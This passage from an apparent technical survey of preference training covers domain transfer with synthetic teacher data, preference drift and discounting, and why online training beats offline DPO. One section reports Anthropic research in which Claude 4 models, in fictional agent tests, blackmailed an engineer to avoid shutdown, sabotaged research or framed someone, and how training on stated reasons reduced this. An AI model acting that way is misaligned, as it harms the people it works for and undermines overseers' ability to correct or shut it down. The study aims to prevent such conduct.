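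Adding news articles and their human-written summaries to the Reddit summaries in the supervised stage changed the ranking of the methods. With Llama, DPO on the same Reddit preferences then reached 68.5% on news, against 60.7% for GRPO and 58.1% for PPO. With OLMo, DPO led GRPO by 11 points and PPO by 24. These are single figures with no reported spread between runs, so small differences mean little, but the reversal appeared in both models. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that how a developer adapts the model to the target domain matters more than which preference method they choose.

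On the cooking questions, the gaps were small for every method. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that readers of both forums value clarity and directness, so a preference for them transfers easily. That may be right, but fine-tuning on the engineering data also made little difference to Llama's cooking answers, which won 61.4% of comparisons before any fine-tuning and 62.0% after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

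Win rates also miss some failures of tone. One user asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey, and whether string beans would do instead. The Llama model trained with DPO on engineering data explained how vegetables soak up fat and prevent smoke and flare-ups. A version that had also seen cooking answers wrote about stock and gravy. Automated judges often rated engineering-style answers like the first as helpful. (Neither version got round to the string beans.)

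### Synthetic preferences from a larger model

Karouzos and colleagues created preference data for the target domain without asking people for judgments. They used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as a teacher to write three responses to each target prompt. Each pair in the dataset had one of these responses as the preferred one and the original human response as the rejected one. The researchers assumed the teacher's responses were better rather than comparing each pair, then checked 200 pairs with GPT-5-nano, which chose the teacher's response 96.5% of the time on news and 97.5% on cooking.

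They then used this synthetic data for both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The win rates on news articles rose sharply for almost every method:

| Method | Llama: Reddit data | Llama: news text in the supervised stage | Llama: synthetic news data | OLMo: Reddit data | OLMo: news text in the supervised stage | OLMo: synthetic news data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36.1% | 57.3% | 83.4% | 39.0% | 40.4% | 70.5% |
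| DPO | 38.3% | 68.5% | 78.5% | 40.1% | 66.9% | 72.3% |
| KTO | 51.1% | 55.4% | 83.0% | 39.6% | 62.1% | 70.2% |
| ORPO | 35.3% | 57.0% | 82.4% | 54.0% | 56.6% | 71.5% |
| PPO | 59.7% | 58.1% | 61.4% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 60.9% |
| GRPO | 58.8% | 60.7% | 80.2% | 42.8% | 55.9% | 68.9% |

The preferences contributed very little to these results. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses only the teacher's responses and not the rejected ones, gave Llama its best result. Adding preference training afterward lowered Llama's win rate, by less than a point with KTO and by 22 points with PPO. For OLMo, the largest gain from any preference method was 1.7 points.

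That leaves two other explanations, the news articles and the teacher. Karouzos and colleagues emphasise the relevance of the domain and point out that a tenth of the synthetic data worked about as well as all of it. Their test rules out sheer quantity as the explanation, but it cannot separate the effect of the articles from that of the teacher, because both were present at either dataset size.

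The supervised runs better separate the effect of subject area from the effect of who wrote the responses. Fine-tuning Llama on news articles with the original human summaries gave a win rate of 54.9% on news, 19 points more than fine-tuning on Reddit. Replacing the human summaries with the teacher's added another 28 points. For OLMo, fine-tuning on the human news summaries gave no improvement over Reddit, while using the teacher's summaries added 32 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing who wrote the summaries.

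The results on Reddit posts support the same conclusion. Llama fine-tuned only on the teacher's news summaries won 95.7% of comparisons on Reddit posts, more than any version trained on human preferences about Reddit posts, because the teacher was a better writer. In OLMo, however, teacher-written news summaries raised the Reddit win rate to 75%, while one DPO run with the Reddit preferences reached 91%.

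The win rate measures how often GPT-5-nano preferred a model's response to a human-written one. The synthetic data had marked human-written responses to the same kind of prompt as rejected, and the judge already preferred the teacher's text to those responses almost every time. A student model could therefore score very well just by copying the teacher's style, whether or not news readers would want it. Karouzos and colleagues did no large-scale human evaluation and warn that the student inherits the teacher's biases.

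In the safety transfer, synthetic data raised OLMo's GRPO score on violent requests from about 47% to 96%. The original human labels recorded only which of two responses was safer, and the safer response can still be harmful. The teacher received written instructions to acknowledge the user's need, refuse firmly and suggest legal alternatives. Much of the gain probably came from adding this standard, which the human pairs did not contain. The score does not measure usefulness, so a model that refused every request would get 100%.

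The synthetic dataset was complete before training began. Models trained on it with DPO, KTO or ORPO still adapted to the new subject without a second round. One-step training can cope with task shift if a developer has the new prompts in advance and a good source of responses to them.

### What happened to variety

The drawback was that the summaries became less varied. Karouzos and colleagues had each Llama model write 16 summaries for each of 500 news prompts, then measured how much the summaries of the same article differed in wording and meaning. They measured variety of wording as the share of distinct word sequences, corrected for length. They measured variety of meaning as one minus the average similarity between numerical representations of the summaries, so a score of zero means that the summaries all have the same meaning.

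| Method | Wording: Reddit data | Wording: synthetic news data | Meaning: Reddit data | Meaning: synthetic news data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| PPO | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Preference training on Reddit data reduced variety in meaning, with DPO scoring about half as high as supervised fine-tuning. On synthetic data, supervised fine-tuning alone lowered the score to 0.07 because the models imitated the teacher's narrow range, and DPO could hardly lower it further. Karouzos and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as preserving diversity, which holds for the synthetic data, but PPO had the least variety of all the models trained on Reddit data.

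Less variety among summaries of the same article isn't necessarily bad. A third measure, of how often the summaries contradict each other, also fell, and Karouzos and colleagues welcome this as a sign of consistent facts. Sameness *across* articles is harder to defend. In the paper's examples, one model's summaries of articles about food trends, tourism on the Greek islands and the rules of football all follow the same template, opening with "The article discusses". The scores in the table don't measure this, because they only compare summaries of a single article.

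### Teaching the reasons

The synthetic news data changed both the subject and the quality of the responses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran experiments that come closer to varying the two separately. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat. This had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat, but the Claude 4 models also worked as agents, operating tools such as email. In fictional test scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

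Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause of such behaviour was a gap in the safety data, rather than some part of training that had accidentally rewarded it. In an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved noticeably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

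The obvious remedy was to train on scenarios like those in the test. The researchers generated thousands of them and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Training on these transcripts reduced Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Choosing transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning gave a worse result, which the researchers attribute to that model being poorly calibrated for this setting. Generating more responses and scoring them with the same model would have repeated its mistakes.

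Changing the content of the responses helped far more. The researchers instructed the model to think about ethics and rules while it wrote, then removed the instruction before training. The assistant still did nothing wrong in these transcripts, but now it also explained its reasons. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

The researchers got the same improvement from a dataset that looked nothing like the test and had only 3 million tokens, against 85 million for the largest set of test-like scenarios. In the smaller dataset, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant has no tools and nothing at stake. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Training on the drafts lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from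 22% to 19%, while training on the rewritten answers to the same prompts lowered it to about 1%.

The model trained on advice also did best in a separate set of automated audits, where training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report the same pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the test-like scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 was not. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. A low rate of misbehaviour on a test can therefore be misleading if the training data resembled the test.

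Training on documents also helped, though by a smaller factor. Training on both texts about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Varying the prompts had a separate, smaller effect. The researchers took ordinary chat prompts for reinforcement learning and added descriptions of unneeded tools and longer, more varied background instructions, but kept the users' requests the same. Behaviour in the agent scenarios improved somewhat faster, so part of the original failure may have come from the unfamiliar format.

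Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show that a fixed set of preference pairs would carry over the same way, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. They tested mainly small and medium-sized Claude models on a limited range of scenarios, and they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

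### New data or the right data

In another experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained two copies of a model on different documents about the same taste in cheese. One set of documents explained the taste by a belief in affordable products, the other by a fondness for America. Both copies then trained on identical conversations expressing the cheese preferences, and each generalised to the value in its own documents. The conversations fitted either value, just as the household comparisons fitted several pairs of weights, so the explanation in the documents determined which value each copy learned.

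A dataset lacks the *right* data when its prompts are suitable but its responses don't show why one answer is better than another. Better answers, stated reasons or a few comparisons that distinguish between the possible explanations can fix this, and all of them can go into a single round of training. The sign of this problem is that results improve when only the responses change, as they did with the teacher's summaries and the rewritten advice.

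A fixed preference dataset needs new data when the missing fact is about the new task or the people who bring it. Explaining the judgments about carpets more fully won't reveal how blunt a frightened tenant wants the advice to be. Someone has to ask tenants, or at least a judge who knows what they want.

A developer can't easily tell beforehand which shortage it has, or whether a given fix will carry over. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) still wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic often generalised poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues discovered that their test-like scenarios were weak only because they had kept a separate set of audits out of training.

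## Preferences that change after the data are collected

A preference dataset with the right prompts and responses can still go out of date when preferences change, which is called preference drift. A new tenancy law can make last year's correct answer wrong, and a joke that once seemed harmless can come to offend people. An assistant built for programmers may gain schoolteachers as users, or its developer may change the policy on how firmly it should correct a user's mistake.

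More judgments usually reduce error, but if they all predate a change in preferences, they only narrow the estimate around an outdated value. Suppose that 80% of labellers preferred a chatty, emoji-filled reply to a plain one in January, and that only 30% prefer it a year later. With 100 judgments from January, a 95% confidence interval for the preference runs from about 72% to 88%. With 10,000, it runs from about 79% to 81%, which is more precise but still far from the current 30%. DPO fitted to the January data gives the chatty reply an implicit reward about 1.4 higher than the plain one's, when it should be about 0.85 lower to match current preferences.

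Adding new judgments to the dataset corrects this only slowly. If a fraction $f$ of the judgments are new, the pooled preference for the chatty reply is $0.8 - 0.5f$, so new judgments must make up more than 60% of the data before DPO even ranks the two replies correctly.

### Discounting by age

Son and colleagues propose non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which gives old judgments less weight. Each pair $i$ needs a time stamp $t_i$ that records when the labeller judged it. With $T$ as the present and $\rho$ again as the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, the loss is

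$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NS}} = \sum_i -\,\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

The only change from ordinary DPO is the factor in $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. Pairs from the latest step have a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a pair 50 steps older than the newest has a weight of $0.95^{50}$, or about 0.08. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

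A simpler alternative, sliding-window DPO, gives full weight to the last $w$ steps and ignores everything earlier.

To compare the two, suppose the dataset has the same number of judgments between the chatty and plain replies at each of 100 steps, and the share preferring the chatty reply fell from 80% to 30% just before the last 20 steps. The correct estimate of current opinion is then 30%. The last column measures precision as the number of equally weighted steps that would give an estimate with the same random error.

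| Treatment of the data | Estimated preference for the chatty reply | Equivalent number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 70% | 100 |
| Discount, $\gamma$ = 0.95 | 48% | 39 |
| Discount, $\gamma$ = 0.9 | 36% | 19 |
| Window of 50 steps | 60% | 50 |
| Window of 20 steps | 30% | 20 |

The 20-step window is exactly the right length because it starts when the opinion changes, but a developer rarely knows when that happens. Discounting older data depends less on knowing the timing, but it never completely removes the influence of the old opinion, and a stronger discount makes the estimate noisier.

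The loss of precision affects every subject, because the weight depends only on a pair's age. Comparisons of advice on getting red wine out of a carpet lose weight as fast as comparisons of emoji, even though the best way to remove the stain has not changed.

Discounting older labels also requires collecting recent ones. If collection had stopped before opinion changed, every judgment of these two replies would come from the 80:20 period, and any weighted average of them would still be about 80%.

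### What the regret bound assumes

Son and colleagues prove a bound on NS-DPO's regret, which is how much less reward the trained policy earns than the best policy when current preferences set the reward. With $n$ pairs and $d$ adjustable numbers in the policy, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\text{regret} \lesssim d\,\sqrt{B}\; n^{-1/4}$$

$B$ is the variation budget, an upper bound on the total distance that the best policy's parameters move over the whole period. They can move gradually or in one jump, but the developer must know $B$ to set the discount used in the theorem, $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B/(dT)}$.

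The theorem also requires some data at every time step and a reference policy whose responses vary in every direction that the reward depends on. Unlike a full language model, the policies are log-linear, as in the earlier carpet example with one weight for small talk and one for instructions.

Halving the bound takes 16 times as many pairs, compared with four times under the usual rate for preferences that never change. This assumes that $B$ stays fixed. In the theorem, the dataset grows in step with time, so if preferences drift at a steady pace, $B$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound gets looser as data accumulate. The bound is therefore useful for preferences that shift and then settle, but much less useful for preferences that keep changing.

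### Tests on simulated drift

The first experiment used a small artificial problem with 16 possible responses and eight parameters. Each of 100 time steps had 20 preference pairs. The true preferences stayed fixed for the first third of the period, rotated gradually during the second, and stayed fixed again for the last. Son and colleagues measured reward accuracy, the share of new pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly by the latest preferences. NS-DPO stayed above 80% for every $\gamma$ they tried between 0.5 and 0.97, while ordinary DPO did worst. (The theorem's formula would recommend about 0.94 here.)

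Sliding-window DPO eventually did about as well with a window of 33 steps, almost exactly the length of the final stable period. A window of 10 steps reached a similar result but trained more slowly. Windows long enough to include conflicting judgments did worse.

They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on three datasets with drift built in:

| Source of the drift | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey opinions moving gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | NS-DPO above 60% accuracy, ordinary DPO around 55% |
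| Labels from one reward model, then from another after step 51, 66 or 81 | NS-DPO above 50% throughout, and ahead by up to 20 points when the change was large and recent |
| A reward for helpfulness giving way gradually to a reward for safety | NS-DPO ahead by more than 10 points |

In the second dataset, the methods performed similarly when no more than 70% of the labels differed between the two reward models. NS-DPO also matched DPO when there was no drift, so the discount did little harm in that case. On the survey data, adding the time step to the prompt so that the model could learn how opinions changed gave no meaningful improvement over DPO.

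These results show that discounting works when newer labels replace older ones, but they are less informative about ordinary practice. For sudden changes in the third dataset, the formula for $\gamma$ used the step at which the change happened, which a developer would have to guess. Reward accuracy also measures how the model ranks existing responses, and nobody judged what the trained models wrote. Above all, the researchers created all the drift by blending data from different countries or switching reward models.

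### Do real judgments drift?

The largest body of evidence on real judges comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the period. For the same voter (identified by network address), it rose by 1.90 points a month, so newcomers with higher standards can't fully explain the rise.

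The voters' choices between answers were much steadier. When they did pick a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model 66.5% of the time, with no trend over more than seven months. Preference pairs may therefore stay valid longer than labels that mark a single response as good or bad, such as those that KTO uses. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in quality between two responses, which stays the same if a rising standard lowers the perceived quality of both equally.

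Particular tastes could still have drifted while the average stayed steady. For example, people might tire of emoji without changing how often they prefer the stronger model. The stronger model's share of votes also fell in 2023, though Chen and colleagues had few votes from that period. Nobody judged the same two answers twice, because the prompts changed even though the models stayed the same.

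Studies that repeat the same question find a lot of inconsistency within days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged stored pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Their preferences may not have changed. Someone who independently chooses one response 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time will repeat their earlier choice with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. To detect preference drift, a developer has to look for a net change in the share of answers favoring each response, because noise changes answers in both directions.

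In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues followed 404 people who chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They completed three to five sessions within about two weeks, and some comparisons were repeated. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. In three of four tests on the least consistent group, a model trained on one session made more errors the further ahead it predicted.

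Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. Keswani and colleagues point out that they may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers better, or forming a considered view, which would make their later ones better. Discounting the earlier answers makes sense only if the second explanation is right, and we can't tell that from the choices alone.

Annotators can also change as they label. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators marked techniques of social influence in texts, then relabelled the same texts after gaining experience. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Newer labels may therefore be better because the annotators have learned the task, even if nobody's values have changed.

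A reward model can also get worse on new data without any drift in preferences. At Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, trained successive reward models for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On judgments of existing conversations, a model trained on data up to late September 2024 was 72.5% accurate on its latest batch but only 56–58% accurate on the next three. Retraining on all the data through December brought accuracy to 74% on both the September and December batches. If annotators had reversed their preferences, the two batches should have conflicted. Nie and colleagues credit consistent annotation guidelines for the lack of conflict. New conversations and new model outputs probably caused most of the drop, and discounting the September judgments would have thrown away good data.

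None of these studies asked people to judge the same model responses again months or years later. Most evidence that drift harms preference-trained language models, and that discounting repairs the harm, still comes from simulations.

Measuring drift may also become harder as people rely on AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models an assistant that learns a user's values with a delay and pulls the user towards what it has learned. Under steady social change, the user in this model lags $1 + \alpha/\lambda$ times as far behind current conditions as they would without the assistant, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the pull and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant updates. With a pull of 0.2 and an update rate of 0.1, the user lags three times as far behind. This too is a mathematical model, not an observation of users, but it describes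 how an outdated assistant could make old judgments look current.

### Updating only what has changed

A change in policy is easier to handle than a change in taste because the developer knows when the policy changed and how. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August update to the Model Spec, the company's description of intended model behaviour, clarified how assistants should handle false premises and removed outdated guidance for older models. After such an update, a developer can search for the preference pairs it affects and leave the rest at full weight.

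Content moderation teams already relabel old examples when a policy changes. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that searches past cases by keyword and by meaning after a policy revision, and moderators then correct the labels and reasons of the affected cases. In the *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026), experts relabel a fixed set of examples under the new policy to see which labels change before anyone changes the moderation system. Relabeling a fixed set of preference pairs would separate changes in preference from the effects of new material, since the responses stay the same. Slow changes in taste are harder to search for, so discounting older data makes more sense for them.

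Written rules can reduce relabelling. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to grade responses against a list of desired and undesired behaviours. When a preference changes, the developer can edit a rule and grade the responses again, provided that someone can put the new preference into words.

The developer must then train the new preferences into a model that has already learned the old ones. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes replay, which adds the loss on a sample of old data to the loss on the new data. Replay helps protect earlier learning, but it counteracts discounting. A replayed sample that still contains the January emoji judgments will teach the model the old preference again, so the developer has to remove or relabel those pairs first.

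Training on the new preferences alone may leave much of the old behaviour in place. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a model trained with DPO first on harmlessness and then on helpfulness kept about three-quarters of its average reward margin for harmless responses. Keeping the earlier behaviour is useful when both preferences still hold, but it would be a problem if the second were meant to replace the first.

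Preference pairs may also do little to change a model's stance on a contested issue. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that models acquired their stances on subjects such as abortion during supervised fine-tuning, and that DPO, PPO and a third preference method then barely changed them. The two preference datasets were general-purpose, so pairs chosen to contrast the old stance with the new one might have a larger effect. If they didn't, a developer would need new demonstrations as well as new comparisons.

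## Sampling fresh responses without collecting new judgments

Generating new responses costs far less than paying people to judge them, so many developers score them with an explicit reward model instead. They fit the reward model once to the original preference pairs, then keep it frozen while the policy trains on its scores. This usually works better than training the policy directly on the pairs, which is puzzling because it adds no new human judgments.

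*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) states the puzzle in terms of information. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, no calculation on a dataset can produce more information about its source than the dataset already holds. Suppose people have compared 1,000 pairs of answers about carpets. Fitting a reward model to those comparisons adds no information about people's preferences. Neither does using it to score new answers from the policy, since those answers come only from the policy's weights and a random number generator. DPO trains on the same 1,000 comparisons without a separate reward model, so by this argument it should do at least as well.

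### A comparison that changes only the responses

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two kinds of training in 2024. To measure quality without collecting new human judgments, they trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons and treated its choices as the truth. They then used it to relabel the training pairs.

The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, a smaller preference model with 770 million parameters first learned from the same pairs. It then picked the better of two responses that the policy had just written, and the policy trained on that choice. Both policies also had 770 million parameters, and both used the IPO loss, averaged over pairs:

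$$\Big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

As before, $\rho$ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The DPO loss keeps falling as $\log \rho$ for the preferred response rises further above $\log \rho$ for the rejected one, whereas the IPO loss reaches zero at a fixed gap, which is 5 when β = 0.1.

The experiment used four datasets: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, its harmlessness conversations, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Each policy's score was its win rate against a strong fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts, with the golden model as judge. Only the opponent had the advantage of training online against the golden model itself.

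Tang and colleagues compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the supervised model, because two training runs may move away from their starting point at different speeds and comparing them after the same number of steps could mislead. Online and offline training both improved win rates at first, then made them worse as the KL grew, a pattern called overoptimisation. At a given KL, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The advantage was larger on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two.

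The tuning favoured offline training, whose results pooled runs with three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths, while the online runs used a single configuration. Tang and colleagues did not equalise the amount of computation, which is higher for online training.

### The same responses in a different order

An obvious explanation is coverage, since an online policy trains on many more responses than a fixed dataset contains. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair that an online run generated, along with the small preference model's choice, and training a new policy offline on the log. In the original order, the log reproduces the online run, because each update uses the same batch as before. (The match had to be very exact. Losing one or two batches made the learning curves diverge drastically.)

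They then trained a new policy on the same responses and labels as the online one, but in shuffled order. On most of the datasets, it did little better than ordinary offline training, so coverage alone could not explain the gap.

After shuffling, a new policy may train at its first step on two answers that the online policy wrote only after thousands of updates. The new policy would almost never write either answer, so learning which is better does little to improve the answers it does write. Mild shuffling did not hurt performance, which dropped only once the order was thoroughly mixed. Responses from a slightly older version of the policy are therefore evidently good enough for training in rounds.

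On Chatbot Arena, however, the shuffled log came much closer to the online result. The log also did well with a simpler loss that only trains the model to imitate the better of two responses, and with that loss even the original Arena pairs worked about as well as online training. As Tang and colleagues increased the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the shuffled log's shortfall shrank on two of the three datasets they tested. The gap between online training and training on the original pairs also narrowed, but more slowly. Coverage may therefore explain more of that gap in today's much larger models than it did in theirs.

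Tang and colleagues tested whether the original responses were too poor to learn from. They used the finished online policies to generate both responses in every pair and the golden model to label them. Offline training on these excellent responses barely improved on the supervised model. In theory, IPO should produce a policy better than the one that generated its data, but the resulting policies were far worse than the online ones. They suspect that the theory fails because it assumes the data could include any possible response.

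Results were still poor when the two responses contrasted more, with one from an early online checkpoint and the other from the final one. They improved when at least one response came from the supervised model, where offline training starts. At the start of training, comparing ordinary answers that the policy might write is more useful than comparing two excellent answers it would not produce.

### Ranking well and writing badly

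Offline training successfully teaches a policy to rank the two responses in each pair. When Tang and colleagues ranked the fixed pairs by the policies' implicit rewards, the offline policies agreed with the golden model 60–70% of the time. The online policies agreed slightly less than half the time, no better than guessing, but they wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy correlated little with response quality.

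A policy can rank a pair correctly without being likely to write the better response. Suppose it gives two answers to a prompt a probability of 10% each, and training lowers the preferred answer to 1% and the rejected one to 0.01%. The preferred answer is now 100 times as probable as the rejected one, so the implicit reward ranks them correctly by a wide margin. But about 19 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that nobody compared.

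The preferred responses in the dataset became less probable in all of Tang and colleagues' runs, and the drop was steepest offline. If the lost probability goes to a bad answer, online training can correct this, because the policy soon generates that answer and the preference model can reject it.

Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is fundamental to alignment. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how the new samples help when their labels come from a model trained on the old data.

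### Why the two methods should agree

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the two methods produce the same policy. The main condition is that the explicit reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy's implicit reward. Both are fitted to the same pairs with the same loss, so they reach the same answer. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the fitted reward $\hat r$ is therefore DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log (\pi_{\text{DPO}} / \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy for this reward. In the exact solution given earlier, each reference probability is multiplied by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$:

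$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)$$

Training a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it produces the same policy as DPO, for any amount of data and any coverage, provided that training finds the exact optimum and the network can represent it. This does not contradict Song and colleagues' coverage theorems, which favour reinforcement learning only because they assume that the explicit reward is bounded.

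Swamy and colleagues then matched these conditions as closely as they could in practice. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO for both the online and offline versions. The explicit reward model started from the same supervised model as the policy, was trained on the same pairs and had just one extra layer. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries.

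Online training still had a higher win rate than offline training, by about 10–12 points with GPT-4o as judge, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the training data. A policy that had already finished offline DPO also improved more from a round of online training, using a reward model fitted to the same pairs, than from a second pass through the original data.

The policy generated all its summaries in one batch before each round, so this "online" training is closer to a single round of iterative DPO than to PPO. Responses can therefore help even when they are not freshly sampled at every step, which fits Tang and colleagues' results with mild shuffling.

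Several explanations for the gap failed in further tests. Nearly tripling the training set by adding new prompts made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that extra examples simply made optimisation easier. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy could not explain the gap either, because it was the same in both versions.

Another test supports Tang and colleagues more than Swamy and colleagues acknowledge. The original human comparisons involved summaries from many models. When Swamy and colleagues replaced these comparisons with pairs written by the supervised model and labelled by GPT-4o, one round of online training starting from that model did only about as well as offline DPO. The first round's advantage disappeared once the fixed dataset was itself on-policy. However, a round that started from the DPO policy still improved it, so the reward model provided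 a useful training signal beyond what DPO had extracted from the data.

### Judging can be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that online training helps when good responses are easier to recognise than to produce. Computer scientists call this a generation–verification gap. In their maze example, a model can judge a route just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one it needs to know which way to turn at every junction.

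If the true reward is simple, a network can learn it from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then finds the complicated policy that earns this reward, which takes computation but no further human data. DPO has to learn that policy directly from the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues describe the reward model as narrowing the search to policies that are best for some simple reward.

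This explanation resolves the puzzle about information, because the data processing inequality limits how much any method can learn from the comparisons but doesn't guarantee that every method will learn all of it. Any method also has to generalize beyond the data, and how it does so depends on its built-in assumptions. A reward model that tends to learn simple rewards has a different built-in assumption from a policy that learns token by token, and the reward model's assumption may be closer to the truth.

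Some evidence suggests that summaries are easier to judge than to write. Swamy and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of several summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy did almost as well as those of the same size, and larger ones did no better. Explicit reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than implicit ones trained on the same pairs.

The explanation further implies that the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks:

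- **Two-word summaries.** With so few words to choose, writing is hardly more complicated than judging. Online training improved the win rate by about one point at most.
- **Matching a reference.** Here the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. A judge that had learned these scores would need to know the human summary, and a model that knew it could simply write it down. Online training gave no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO gave a slight one, so the policy had not yet reached its limit.

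Coverage could also explain the two-word result more simply. Summaries were limited to five tokens, compared with 53 in the main experiment, so a fixed dataset can cover far more of the summaries that a policy might write, which would narrow the gap. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain this way because its summaries were of normal length. It shows that fresh responses help little unless the judge can learn the reward, but not that the reward has to be simpler than the policy, because an inaccurate reward model would have failed whatever the cause of its inaccuracy.

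### Why implicit rewards are worse judges

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that implicit rewards are usually less accurate than explicit ones. But they reject the popular explanation that an implicit reward is hard to learn because the same network must also learn to write the answers it scores highly.

A policy can rank answers correctly and still rarely generate a correct one. Its implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Suppose the reference policy generates a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the margin is 1 and β is 0.1. The factor is then about 22,000, so the trained policy may still generate a correct answer only once in about 45 million attempts.

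To test this, they trained billion-parameter models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. On new examples, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit one 98.0%, but the policy behind the implicit reward never produced a correct cycle.

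This rules out one version of the argument about generation and verification, but not Swamy and colleagues' claim that a simple reward takes fewer comparisons to learn. It also helps explain Tang and colleagues' results by showing that a policy can do well at DPO's ranking task without learning to write good answers.

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to implicit rewards' greater dependence on exact wording. An explicit reward model scores a response from the network's internal representation of the whole text, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. An implicit reward adds up the probabilities of individual tokens. If labellers prefer "Blot the stain, don't rub it", training may not raise the implicit reward of "Dab at the mark instead of scrubbing", and may even lower it. In tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, explicit rewards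 were more accurate on paraphrased and translated responses. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, implicit rewards did as well or better. The advantage of an explicit reward model is greatest for reworded answers to familiar questions, which make up much of what a policy produces as it trains.

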